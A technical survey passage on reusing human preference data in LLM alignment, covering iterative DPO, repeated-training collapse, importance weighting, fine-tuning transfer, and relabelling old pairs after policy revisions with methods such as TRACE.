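If people label every round, five rounds of 10,000 prompts take at least 50,000 comparisons. Most research papers use a cheaper method, in which people label only an initial set of pairs and a reward model trained on those pairs labels every later round. Distribution shift gradually makes that reward model less accurate. One compromise is to buy a small batch of human labels each round and retrain the reward model before it labels the rest. Pan and colleagues describe another compromise, in which the developer samples and labels one fresh batch before training and mixes it with older pairs, so no judge is needed during training.

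Meta trained successive versions of Llama 2 with reinforcement learning and by having them imitate the model's highest-scoring samples. Early versions imitated only samples from the version just before. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta brought back the best samples from earlier versions.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds and used DPO instead of PPO. Annotators compared responses from the latest models in each round. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but ran DPO only on the latest batches. This makes sense given Nie and colleagues' table, in which old batches didn't harm a reward model as long as it also had new ones. Meta's technical report gives the mix of comparisons, about 82% of them general English, but not the total, so it can't be compared with Llama 2's 1.4 million.

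### When fresh responses help

Fresh responses do not help every model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either old pairs, with responses that other models had written for UltraFeedback, or fresh pairs sampled from the model being trained. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

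| Pairs in round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Old, old | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Old, fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, old | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 did best with fresh pairs in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, needed old pairs first and then gained a lot from fresh ones. Phi-2 did slightly better with old pairs throughout, though neither kind changed it much. Sun and colleagues explain these results with two stages. In the first, the model rarely writes a good response, so comparing its own samples teaches it little, and it learns more from varied responses by other models. In the second, it writes well and learns more from its own samples.

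They also propose a test for choosing between old and fresh pairs. For each prompt, it takes two stored responses and two new ones, and compares each new response with each stored one. If the new responses win more than half the comparisons, the test favors training on fresh pairs. New responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3 and 23% for Phi-2. For Zephyr, they won 40% at the start and 66% after a round on old pairs, which correctly predicted the switch to fresh pairs. The test failed once, for Zephyr after a first round on fresh pairs, when new responses won 58% but old pairs produced the larger gain. With people as judges, 500 prompts would take 2,000 comparisons, a small cost compared with a full round of labels.

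Part of the advantage of fresh pairs comes from their quality. In Zephyr's second round, Sun and colleagues also tried pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These raised the win rate to 29.3%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the one from Zephyr's own fresh responses. That fits Pan and colleagues' earlier finding that the quality of the preferred response matters most.

### When repeated training becomes unstable

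Each round of repeated DPO influences the data for the next one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out where this leads for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. They mainly analyse IPO, the variant with a fixed target for the margin, because its solution is simple, and they reach similar conclusions for DPO. With τ as the strength of the penalty, the model after round t is

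$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_{\text{ref},t}(y)\, e^{W_t(y)/\tau}$$

where $W_t(y)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers y to a response drawn from that round's samples. The developer controls two other settings. The first, α, is how far the reference model follows the current model, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a full reset every round. The second, λ, is the share of samples that come from the current model instead of a fixed older source.

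Suppose 73% of labellers prefer response A to B, and these are the only two responses. The difference between W(A) and W(B) is then always 0.23. With τ at 0.1, one round multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2.3}$, or about 10, so a model that began with an even split writes A 91% of the time. If the developer keeps the original reference, every later round also ends at 91%. With a full reset, the factors multiply, and A reaches 99% after two rounds and 99.9% after three, even though only 73% of labellers prefer it.

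Chen and colleagues prove that a full reset always leads to this collapse when preferences are consistently ordered in a fairly strong sense. Mixing in old samples does not prevent it. With a partial reset, the concentration grows with λ/(τ(1 − α)). Concentration on the best response may be harmless for a factual question, but it removes answers that a sizeable minority prefers. It also makes the next round of labelling less useful, because labellers would be comparing nearly identical responses.

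Circular preferences cause a different problem. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability ½ + a, the model may never settle. It favours A, then learns that C beats A, then that B beats C. This happens when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

When a = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, with a fixed reference and only fresh samples, the left side is 3, so the model keeps cycling. Drawing half the samples from a fixed, even mix of the three responses lowers the left side to 0.75, and a model that starts near an even split returns to it. With a full reset, the left side always exceeds 1.

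To test this, Chen and colleagues took human ratings of responses from a public dataset, HelpSteer, and built 4,924 sets of four responses with consistent preferences and 118 with circular ones. They then applied the formula for 3,000 rounds. Oscillation and concentration both grew with α and with λ/τ, as the theory predicts, but they did not train a language model. In practice, developers run only a handful of rounds, and training does not reach the exact solution. Loss of variety is therefore a more immediate concern than endless cycling, which is unlikely under these conditions, because variety is lost in only three rounds in the example above.

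Even a single round of training can optimize a model too far against its reward model. The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. User engagement fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot began overusing emojis. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

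### Seeking the gains of iteration offline

Repeated DPO can outperform a single round even when a reward model labels the later rounds and no further human judgements are used. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the improvement comes partly from fresh responses and partly from the separate reward model. Their reward model estimated preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward when both were trained from the same starting model on the same pairs.

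DP3O adds a reward model to ordinary DPO. The developer trains the reward model on the stored pairs, uses it to estimate the probability of each stored label, and replaces the label with a weighted average of the label and that estimate. For example, if the reward model gives the stored label a probability of 0.6 and the two are weighted equally, the target is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The DPO loss for that pair is then lowest at a margin of 1.39, instead of continuing to fall as the margin grows. The method needs no new responses or labels.

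The team compared the methods on Pythia-2.8B, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. The win rates below are averages of the results against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. In two of the settings, the team reversed some labels at random.

| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.9 hours |
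| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.6 hours |
| Repeated DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 hours |

The paper's abstract describes DP3O as comparable to repeated DPO, but with the original labels DP3O achieved only half the gain. DP3O has the advantage when labels are unreliable. With 45% of the labels reversed, the reward model was poor, and repeated DPO got worse with every round because it trained on that model's choices as if they were certain. A developer who doubts the old labels therefore has good reason to avoid repeated rounds of DPO until a reward model has been checked against new labels.

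### Correcting old pairs without new labels

A reward model would ideally learn from pairs that the current model wrote. Importance weighting approximates this by counting each old pair in proportion to how much more likely the current model is to produce it. Ackermann and colleagues derive the weight as follows. Let ℓ be the reward model's loss on one labelled pair. Its average over the current model's pairs can be rewritten as an average over the old model's:

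$$\sum P_{\text{now}}(x, y_w, y_l)\, \ell = \sum P_{\text{old}}(x, y_w, y_l)\, \frac{P_{\text{now}}(x, y_w, y_l)}{P_{\text{old}}(x, y_w, y_l)}\, \ell$$

The probability of a labelled pair is the probability of the prompt, times that of each response, times that of the label. The prompts and the labellers are the same in both cases, so those factors cancel and leave

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)\; p_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\; p_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

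The label's probability cancels only if people would still judge the pair the same way, so this method cannot fix labels that a new written policy has made wrong. It also needs the old model's log-probabilities, which a developer should save with each response when sampling it.

In the earlier DPO example, the supportive answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the refusal's fell by 1. If the reference model wrote both responses, the logarithm of the pair's weight is 2 − 1 = 1, so the weight is about 2.7. In the run where both responses lost probability, the logarithm is −3 − 6 = −9, so the weight is about 0.0001 and the pair has almost no effect.

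Weights can become extreme because small changes in token probabilities multiply across a response. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a pair of 300-token responses gets a weight of $e^{12}$, or about 163,000.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. Suppose a developer has 100 old pairs, one with a weight of 90 and 99 with a weight of 0.1. The average weight is about 1, but a single label provides 90% of the total. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted pairs that would be about as informative:

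$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{99.9^2}{8{,}101} \approx 1.2$$

The developer paid for 100 labels and is effectively using one. If 73% of labellers would prefer one response in the dominant pair, the recorded label has a 27% chance of favouring the other, and the reward model would then learn mainly from that label. The same problem appears in general form in Ackermann and colleagues' guarantee, where the error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, but the part due to chance shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight is ten times as high, offsetting it therefore takes 100 times as many pairs.

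The usual remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1, which reduces the noise but leaves some of the original bias. The team's full procedure trains the model with PPO for 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model on the reweighted old pairs, makes the current model the new reference, and then resumes training. In tests that used a larger reward model in place of human labellers, three such stages gave Pythia-1B a 73.6% win rate on summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. Qwen2.5-1.5B's win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on chat.

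These gains are weaker evidence for importance weighting than they appear. In a separate comparison on Pythia-1B, ordinary PPO reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference model while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The team also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007, so most old pairs probably counted almost equally. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, moving the reference also causes collapse, which is a reason to limit the number of stages.

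In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*, Qiyuan, Bai and colleagues (2025) assume that when a model is trained on old preference pairs, the set of responses it might give stays fairly stable and mainly their order of probability changes. If so, the developer can re-rank stored responses instead of sampling new ones. The method extracts the model's internal judgement of which responses are safe, then uses it to estimate the confidence of each label and reorder the preference data. Qiyuan and colleagues report much better safety and say that the method avoids roughly 300 times the computing. The assumption is more plausible for safety, where most responses either refuse or comply, than for open-ended chat. Relying on the model's judgement is also risky if that judgement needs correcting.

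Unlabelled new responses can also help. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model on labelled text of one kind and unlabelled text of another. They train it so that its internal representations of the two kinds are indistinguishable. This raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. When the labels covered short arguments and the test used long essays, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, but a reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86. They did not test a model that changes during training. The essay result suggests that after a large shift, unlabelled text provides only a small part of the benefit of new labels.

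### Replacing the base model

When a new base model arrives, every stored response becomes off-policy. The evidence on training with off-policy pairs is mixed. *CroCo* (2026) tested this directly by training EuroLLM-9B on pairs written by a smaller model, aya-3B. The gains were often close to zero and never exceeded 1.7 points, whereas pairs of EuroLLM's own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to who wrote the responses, not their quality, though this is hard to establish when the other writer has only 3 billion parameters. Zephyr's large gain from Llama-3's responses shows that pairs from another model can help when that model is stronger.

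Importance weighting is unlikely to help here, because two unrelated models can assign very different probabilities to a long response. They may also split text into different tokens, which complicates methods that need the old model's probabilities. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes RePO, an alternative to DPO, with a version that doesn't need them. It outperformed DPO on mathematics when small Llama and Gemma models learned from pairs written by Qwen models.

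A developer can sometimes reuse what the old model learned from the preference pairs instead of reusing the pairs themselves. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtract the old base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and add the difference to the new base model. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and the same weight is 0.48 in the new base, it becomes 0.51. This takes no training or labels. The table shows the result of moving Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.0 8B to Llama 3.1 8B.

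| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 base with Llama 3.0's fine-tuning | 79.8% | 29.9% | 83.3% |
| Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 86.5% | 50.3% | 80.5% |

The transferred model followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own version but was much weaker on hard mathematics. The effects of preference training also carried over. Lin and colleagues took the changes made by fine-tuning Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1, and applied them to Llama 3.0. The resulting model scored 69.1% on IFEval with the changes from supervised fine-tuning alone and 82.9% with the changes up to the end of DPO. Tülu 3 itself scored 81.7% at that stage.

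The method works only between closely related models. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B on mathematics and added the resulting weight changes to other checkpoints. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K without fine-tuning and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. Adding changes from a checkpoint slightly earlier in the final stage of pretraining raised the untuned score to 77.1%, while adding changes from a very early one lowered it to 19.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning from that point easily repaired the damage, reaching 78.6%. Adding weight changes also requires the two models to have the same layout. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes another way to carry fine-tuning to a new release without training data, and suggests removing or repeating layers when the two models have different numbers of them.

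Lin and colleagues measured knowledge, reasoning and the ability to follow explicit instructions. They did not test whether a transferred model still refuses unsafe requests or handles a subject like severe anxiety as the written policy requires. A developer can still use the transferred model to write the first responses for labelling. These responses should resemble the finished model's answers more closely than anything in the old collection, so their labels are likely to stay useful for longer.

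## Reusing old comparisons when the written policy changes

Unlike a new base model, a new written policy can make old labels wrong, so the developer has to find out which ones are wrong before training on them again. Paying people to relabel everything is slow and expensive. Sen Sharma and colleagues add that it can produce inconsistent labels, because revised guidelines are ambiguous and annotators' readings of them drift. *PolicyAlign* (2026) warns that a model trained only on new examples may forget what it learned before.

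Sen Sharma and colleagues propose TRACE (triage and re-align by alignment conflict evaluation), which keeps the old preference pairs and has an AI judge check them against the new written policy. It also needs the model trained under the old policy. Developers who fine-tune another company's model often can't use TRACE because they don't have the original preference pairs.

### Sorting the old pairs

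The judge reads each response separately and decides whether it complies with the new written policy. It never compares the two. The two verdicts determine what happens to the pair:

| Old preferred response | Old dispreferred response | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies or not | Retain |
| Breaks the rules | Complies | Reverse the label |
| Breaks the rules | Breaks the rules | Suppress both responses |

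A pair is kept if the old preferred response complies with the revised policy, whatever the dispreferred response contains. The judge therefore needs to read the dispreferred response only when the preferred one does not comply.

The judge checks both responses in a conflict because the one that lost under the old policy isn't necessarily right under the new one. A label doesn't record why a response lost, and the reason may still apply. For example, the old version of one policy that Sen Sharma and colleagues used in their tests required the model to refuse specific medical advice, and the new version also forbids any discussion of alternative medicine. Suppose a user asks for help with insomnia. In the old preferred response, the model declines to recommend a drug but describes a homeopathic remedy. In the dispreferred response, it prescribes a dose of sleeping pills. The first response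 breaks the new rule and the second still breaks the old one, so reversing the label would train the model to prescribe drugs.

Reversing old labels can be right for another rule in the same revision. The old version forbade personal attacks, while the new one calls for sharp, even confrontational criticism when a user requests feedback. If the old label favoured gentle comments on a poem over blunt ones, the blunt ones may now be correct. But the new rule still forbids hateful feedback, so a response rejected for being hateful should not become the preferred one.

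A revision that adds requirements can make both responses in a large share of pairs fail the new policy. In the other test, the new rules require a response, where relevant, to admit uncertainty, consider different cultures, offer constructive alternatives and give sources. Few responses written before the revision would do all of this. The supportive answer about anxiety, which includes a remark that coping strategies differ across cultures, came from a model already trained with TRACE.

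### A loss for each group

For a reversed pair, TRACE uses the DPO loss with the two responses swapped. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this an IPO loss, but the formula on their project page is DPO's and lacks IPO's fixed target for the margin.

When both responses break the rules, TRACE lowers the probability of each with a loss called negative preference optimisation (NPO):

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(y) = -\log \sigma\left( -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

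Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses the DPO loss without the preferred response's term. With β at 0.3, the value in the published code, the loss for each response starts at 0.693. Once the response's log-probability has fallen by 10, the loss is 0.049 and the push to lower it further is about a tenth as strong as at the start. Because the push weakens, NPO is safer than lowering the probability without limit, which can ruin a model.

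NPO doesn't determine which responses gain the lost probability. They could be just as bad, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found. TRACE therefore has an optional version in which a person or a language model writes a compliant response, and the model being trained learns to prefer it to the old preferred one. This costs more, but only the pairs with two bad responses need it.

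Retained pairs have a different role. TRACE does not train the model on their preferences again. It uses a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions on the old preferred response close to those of the reference model, which is the model as it was before the revision. The full loss is

$$L = \sum_{\text{conflicts}} w_i L_i + \alpha \sum_{\text{retained}} \text{KL}_j$$

where the conflicts are the reversed and suppressed pairs, and α is 0.1 in the published code.

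### Weighting the conflicts by gradient

The weight $w_i$ measures whether training on one conflict would move the model towards the new written policy as a whole. To estimate that overall direction, TRACE builds a small batch of pairs that follow the new rules and computes its gradient, $g$. It then computes the gradient $g_i$ of each conflict's own loss and multiplies the two:

$$w_i = g \cdot g_i$$

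The theory behind this formula also includes the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which nobody can compute for billions of parameters. Sen Sharma and colleagues replace it with a constant.

Suppose the model had only two parameters and $g$ was (2, 1). A conflict with the gradient (1.5, 0.5) gets an initial weight of 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, and one with (0.5, 0.5) gets 1.5. A conflict with (−1, 2) gets 0 because its gradient is at right angles to $g$. One with (−1, 0.5) gets −1.5, which TRACE raises to 0 so that the pair has no effect. Dividing each weight by the total of 5 gives final weights of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0.

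Zhang, Wang and colleagues' influence estimate uses the same product as TRACE. Training on only the pairs that scored highest on this estimate eventually did harm, so TRACE could have the same problem, because it gives such pairs the most weight.

The "gold-standard" batch used to compute $g$ is also rougher than its name suggests. In the published setting, it contains 100 pairs, of which about a third are retained and another third are reversed. For the rest, TRACE pairs a response that breaks the rules with a randomly chosen compliant response, usually from a different prompt. Such a pair may therefore rank a compliant answer about tax fraud above a rule-breaking answer about anxiety. These pairs may still indicate the general style of a compliant response, but they don't show how to answer the prompt.

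### How well TRACE worked

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and a synthetic set in which GPT-4o wrote both responses to each prompt. Their published code uses GPT-4o to sort the pairs. GPT-4o also measures policy agreement, the share of the trained model's responses that comply with the new written policy. A model that had learned GPT-4o's misreadings of the rules would still score well on this measure.

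The table compares TRACE with plain DPO that had access to the same judge, on PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Old pairs used | Llama, plain DPO | Llama, TRACE | Gemma, plain DPO | Gemma, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 35.9% | 55.9% | 37.1% | 54.4% |
| 10,000 | 46.5% | 65.5% | 48.2% | 66.9% |
| 20,000 | 52.2% | 70.7% | 53.9% | 71.8% |

TRACE did slightly better with 5,000 pairs than plain DPO did with 20,000, so most of its advantage comes from how it uses the judge's verdicts. But even with 20,000 pairs, more than a quarter of TRACE's responses broke the new rules.

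A second comparison is with DPO-Gold, a model trained by DPO on fully relabelled data. Human annotators preferred DPO-Gold's responses to TRACE's in 68.2% of cases on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% on the synthetic set. But in the published code GPT-4o does this relabelling too, so the comparison doesn't show how TRACE would do against a model trained on data relabelled by people. It is also unclear why DPO-Gold reached 73.8% policy agreement when plain DPO with the same judge reached only 52% to 54%.

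The annotators also saw responses from U2A, a baseline that only suppresses unwanted responses. On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues write that TRACE closes 81.8% of the gap between this baseline and full relabelling. In their table, however, 81.8% is the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred TRACE to U2A. A method could win 81.8% of comparisons with a weak baseline and still be far worse than full relabelling.

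Policy agreement was 55.8% for U2A, 70.2% for TRACE and 73.8% for DPO-Gold, so TRACE closed 14.4 points of the 18-point gap between U2A and DPO-Gold, or 80%. The human judgements give a less clear estimate. Annotators preferred DPO-Gold to U2A in 87.1% of cases, and converting the three win rates to Bradley-Terry scores gives a share of the gap between 60% and 79%, depending on the two comparisons chosen. There is also some doubt about what the annotators compared, because the 2025 version of the paper describes training the models back from the new rules to the old ones but says that annotators picked the response that best followed the new rules.

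Sen Sharma and colleagues removed parts of TRACE one at a time in experiments on Llama to see which ones matter. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the last column is the share of attacks that got the model to break the rules.

| Version | Policy agreement | MMLU | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | 70.7% | 70.2% | 27.3% |
| No sorting: all responses suppressed | 58.1% | 70.2% | 24.6% |
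| No gradient weights | 62.8% | 69.5% | 32.1% |
| No KL penalty | 71.5% | 64.1% | 29.8% |

Sorting contributed most to policy agreement, and the gradient weights helped even though they came from a rough batch. The KL penalty slightly reduced agreement but prevented a six-point loss of general knowledge. The model resisted attacks better without sorting, perhaps because suppressing everything makes it refuse more often.

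TRACE was more vulnerable to attacks than full relabelling (DPO-Gold). When an attacker wrapped a harmful request in a fictional story, 27.3% of attempts succeeded against TRACE, compared with 11.3% against DPO-Gold. When the attacker told the model not to refuse, the figures were 19.7% and 12.8%. A developer revising a safety rule because people are exploiting it should therefore be cautious about relying on TRACE alone.

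Models trained with TRACE also lost some general ability. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the score fell from 81.4% to 78.2% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF and to 77.3% after training on the synthetic set. With DPO-Gold, the scores were 81.3% and 81.4%. The drop with TRACE is larger than the reported margins of error, although the paper's abstract says that TRACE does not degrade general utility. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics barely changed, so a developer needs to run several kinds of test after a revision to catch such losses.

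### How many pairs the judge misfiles

Suppose a developer has 20,000 old pairs. Under the new written policy, 15,000 are still valid, 3,500 need reversing and 1,500 have two bad responses. The judge is right about each response 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent.

A valid pair stays in place if the judge is right about the preferred response, so the judge puts 5% of these pairs, or 750, in the wrong group. It puts a conflict in the right group only if it is right about both responses, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time.

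| Correct action | Pairs | Filed as retain | Filed in the right conflict group | Filed in the wrong conflict group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain | 15,000 | 14,250 | – | 750 |
| Reverse | 3,500 | 175 | 3,159 | 166 |
| Suppress both | 1,500 | 75 | 1,354 | 71 |

In total, about 1,240 pairs are misfiled. The judge flags 5,500 pairs as conflicts, but 750 of these, about one in seven, are false alarms. For each false alarm, TRACE trains the model away from a response that the new rules allow. The judge misses another 250 conflicts, which stay among the retained pairs, where the KL penalty holds the model to behaviour that the new rules forbid.

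People would have to review the 5,500 flagged pairs, just over a quarter of the collection. If they made no mistakes, only the 250 missed conflicts would remain.

False alarms matter more when a revision is narrow. If only 200 of the 20,000 pairs were in conflict, the same judge would find 190 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. The developer can avoid most of these false alarms by first selecting pairs on the subject that changed. With 1,000 such pairs, including all 200 conflicts, the judge would raise only 40.

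Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by randomly flipping some of the sorting labels. With 10% flipped, TRACE's policy agreement fell from 70.2% to 67.4%, and with 20% flipped it fell to 61.5%. DPO-Gold fell further, from 73.8% to 62.4%. These results are reassuring about scattered mistakes, but random flips don't test what happens when the judge misreads a rule every time, so people still need to check some pairs for each changed rule, including pairs the judge retained.

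### Changes that a yes-or-no test misses

Many revisions change which of two acceptable responses is better without forbidding either. For example, a new policy might still allow the model to refer people with anxiety to a professional, but say that a supportive answer is usually better. If an old label favours the referral, the judge marks it as compliant and TRACE retains the pair. The KL penalty then keeps the model close to its old behaviour on the referral, even though the revision was meant to shift it towards supportive answers.

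Sen Sharma and colleagues say that a pair with two compliant responses contains no new preference signal. The two verdicts don't provide one, but the revised policy may still favor a different response than the old policy did. To detect this, the judge would have to compare the responses or give each a graded score.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that takes the current safety rules and a conversation as input and gives the last response a graded score from 0 to 1. To train it, the team took existing conversations and had language models write stricter and more lenient versions of each rule. The reward model could then learn how the same conversation should score under different rules, without new human labels. When the team checked 100 pairs of these rules by hand, 85% were in the intended order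 of strictness.

On two benchmarks with changing safety rules, the reward model achieved F1 scores of 94.6% and 75.8%. F1 accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, so these scores are not directly comparable to the 95% accuracy in the example above. But the gap between them suggests that a developer should measure a judge's accuracy on the new rules themselves. The reward model rates only how safe a response is, so its ratings would not help with a revision about tone or length.

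Sorting old pairs doesn't help with subjects the pairs don't cover, which may include the principles for users under 18 that OpenAI added to its Model Spec. TRACE would find few conflicts there, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the old pairs are enough. A developer can check for such gaps before sorting by counting how many stored prompts each new rule applies to. If a rule applies to only a handful, the developer needs new prompts and responses, which a language model can help write.

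Old comparisons can also cover a familiar subject poorly, because the current model may break the new rule in ways that no stored response does.

### Giving recent labels more weight

A simpler approach is to trust recent labels more than old ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$\gamma^{\,T - t - 1}$$

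Here t is the time step when someone gave the label, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a label from the latest step counts fully, one from 14 steps earlier counts about half, and one from 50 steps earlier counts 8%. The method requires only a date on each label and doesn't use a judge.

Son and colleagues tested the discount on Llama-2-7B with 10,000 preference pairs spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the earlier pairs and a different one labelled the later pairs, to simulate a sudden change in preferences. The table shows how the discount increases the influence of the later labels.

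| New preferences begin at step | Share of labels that are new | Their share of the total weight, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the change came late and most preferences reversed, plain DPO learned the old preferences because they made up most of the data. Non-stationary DPO was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting the current ones. The two methods did equally well when preferences did not change. In another test, opinions shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final opinions correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for DPO.

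These results measure how well the model ranks existing responses, not how well it writes new ones. The largest gains also came from extreme changes. When 70% or fewer of the UltraFeedback labels changed, non-stationary DPO did about as well as DPO. In the example of 20,000 pairs, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the benefit might be small.

The discount also reduces the value of old labels that are still correct. When γ is 0.95, 10,000 labels spread evenly over 100 steps are equivalent to about 3,900 equally weighted ones, by the formula for effective sample size in the previous section. This loss affects every subject, including those that the revision didn't touch. Son and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is correspondingly weak. Their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for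 comparable bounds under fixed preferences, which shrink with the square root.

Son and colleagues designed non-stationary DPO for changes whose timing and content nobody knows. A written revision has a date and a text, so a developer can discount only the old labels on the affected subjects. Even then, the method does not help on the day of the revision, because every label still follows the old rules. TRACE can correct labels that day. Non-stationary DPO is better suited to gradual changes in people's preferences, which may never appear in a written policy and which a compliance judge would not detect.

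### Changing the weight of stored qualities

If a revision changes only how much different qualities matter, a developer who stored them separately may not need to relabel anything. Suppose people scored the two answers about anxiety on helpfulness and caution, each from 0 to 1:

| | Helpfulness | Caution | Total, weights 40% and 60% | Total, weights 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
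| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The new weights change the preferred response from the refusal to the supportive answer. The developer can recompute every label in seconds and run DPO again. This works even when both responses are acceptable, where TRACE's yes-or-no test fails. But people have to score each quality separately from the start, which costs more than giving each pair one overall label.

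Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) also avoid the new training run in *Rewarded soups*. They train one copy of the model for each quality, all from the same starting point, then average the copies' parameters. If a parameter is 0.50 in the helpfulness model and 0.60 in the caution model, weights of 40% and 60% give an average of 0.56. If a revision reverses the weights, the average becomes 0.54.

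Averaging the parameters of two networks could easily produce nonsense, but Rame and colleagues argue that it works here because fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only slightly, so the copies stay close together. They tested it by training LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning to write summaries, using one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The averaged models offered about the same trade-offs as models trained separately for each weighting of the two rewards, with slightly worse results on news and slightly better results on Reddit posts.

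Averaging saves more training runs as the number of qualities grows. With four qualities and weights in steps of 10%, training a model for every possible combination would take 286 runs, while averaging takes four.

The theoretical guarantee applies only if the new goal is a weighted sum of the stored qualities and no other way of training offers better trade-offs. Many written rules can't be expressed as such a sum. For example, a rule might require more supportive answers about anxiety but no extra willingness to discuss drug doses. Raising the weight on helpfulness changes both, because the same average applies to every prompt. A requirement that nobody scored, such as citing sources, needs new labels and another training run.

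Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, adjust the overall strength of preference training instead. As a model writes, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Their method mixes the logits of the trained model and the reference model:

$$\text{mixed logits} = \lambda \times \text{trained} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{reference}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the trained model, and setting it above 1 amplifies the changes from training. Each value of λ approximates retraining with β divided by λ.

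In the earlier worked example, the refusal's log-probability was 2 higher than the supportive answer's under the reference model and 1 lower after training. If λ is applied to whole responses, a value of 0.5 would make the refusal's log-probability 0.5 higher, so the model would slightly favour refusing. A value of 2 would make it 4 lower, so the supportive answer would be about 55 times as probable as the refusal.

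Zhu and colleagues can train a model to reproduce the mixture, or add a small extra layer that lets the developer adjust λ while the model is in use. The extra layer takes more memory and slows the model down. On Llama-3.1-8B, it gave the following length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 20.2% for ordinary DPO:

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 3.1% | 12.2% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 20.9% |

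Setting λ above 1 can do damage that a single benchmark doesn't show. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.7% to 31.0%. But on a different benchmark, the model's score for the second reply in a conversation fell from 6.70 to 5.58 out of 10, below the 7.01 it had before preference training.

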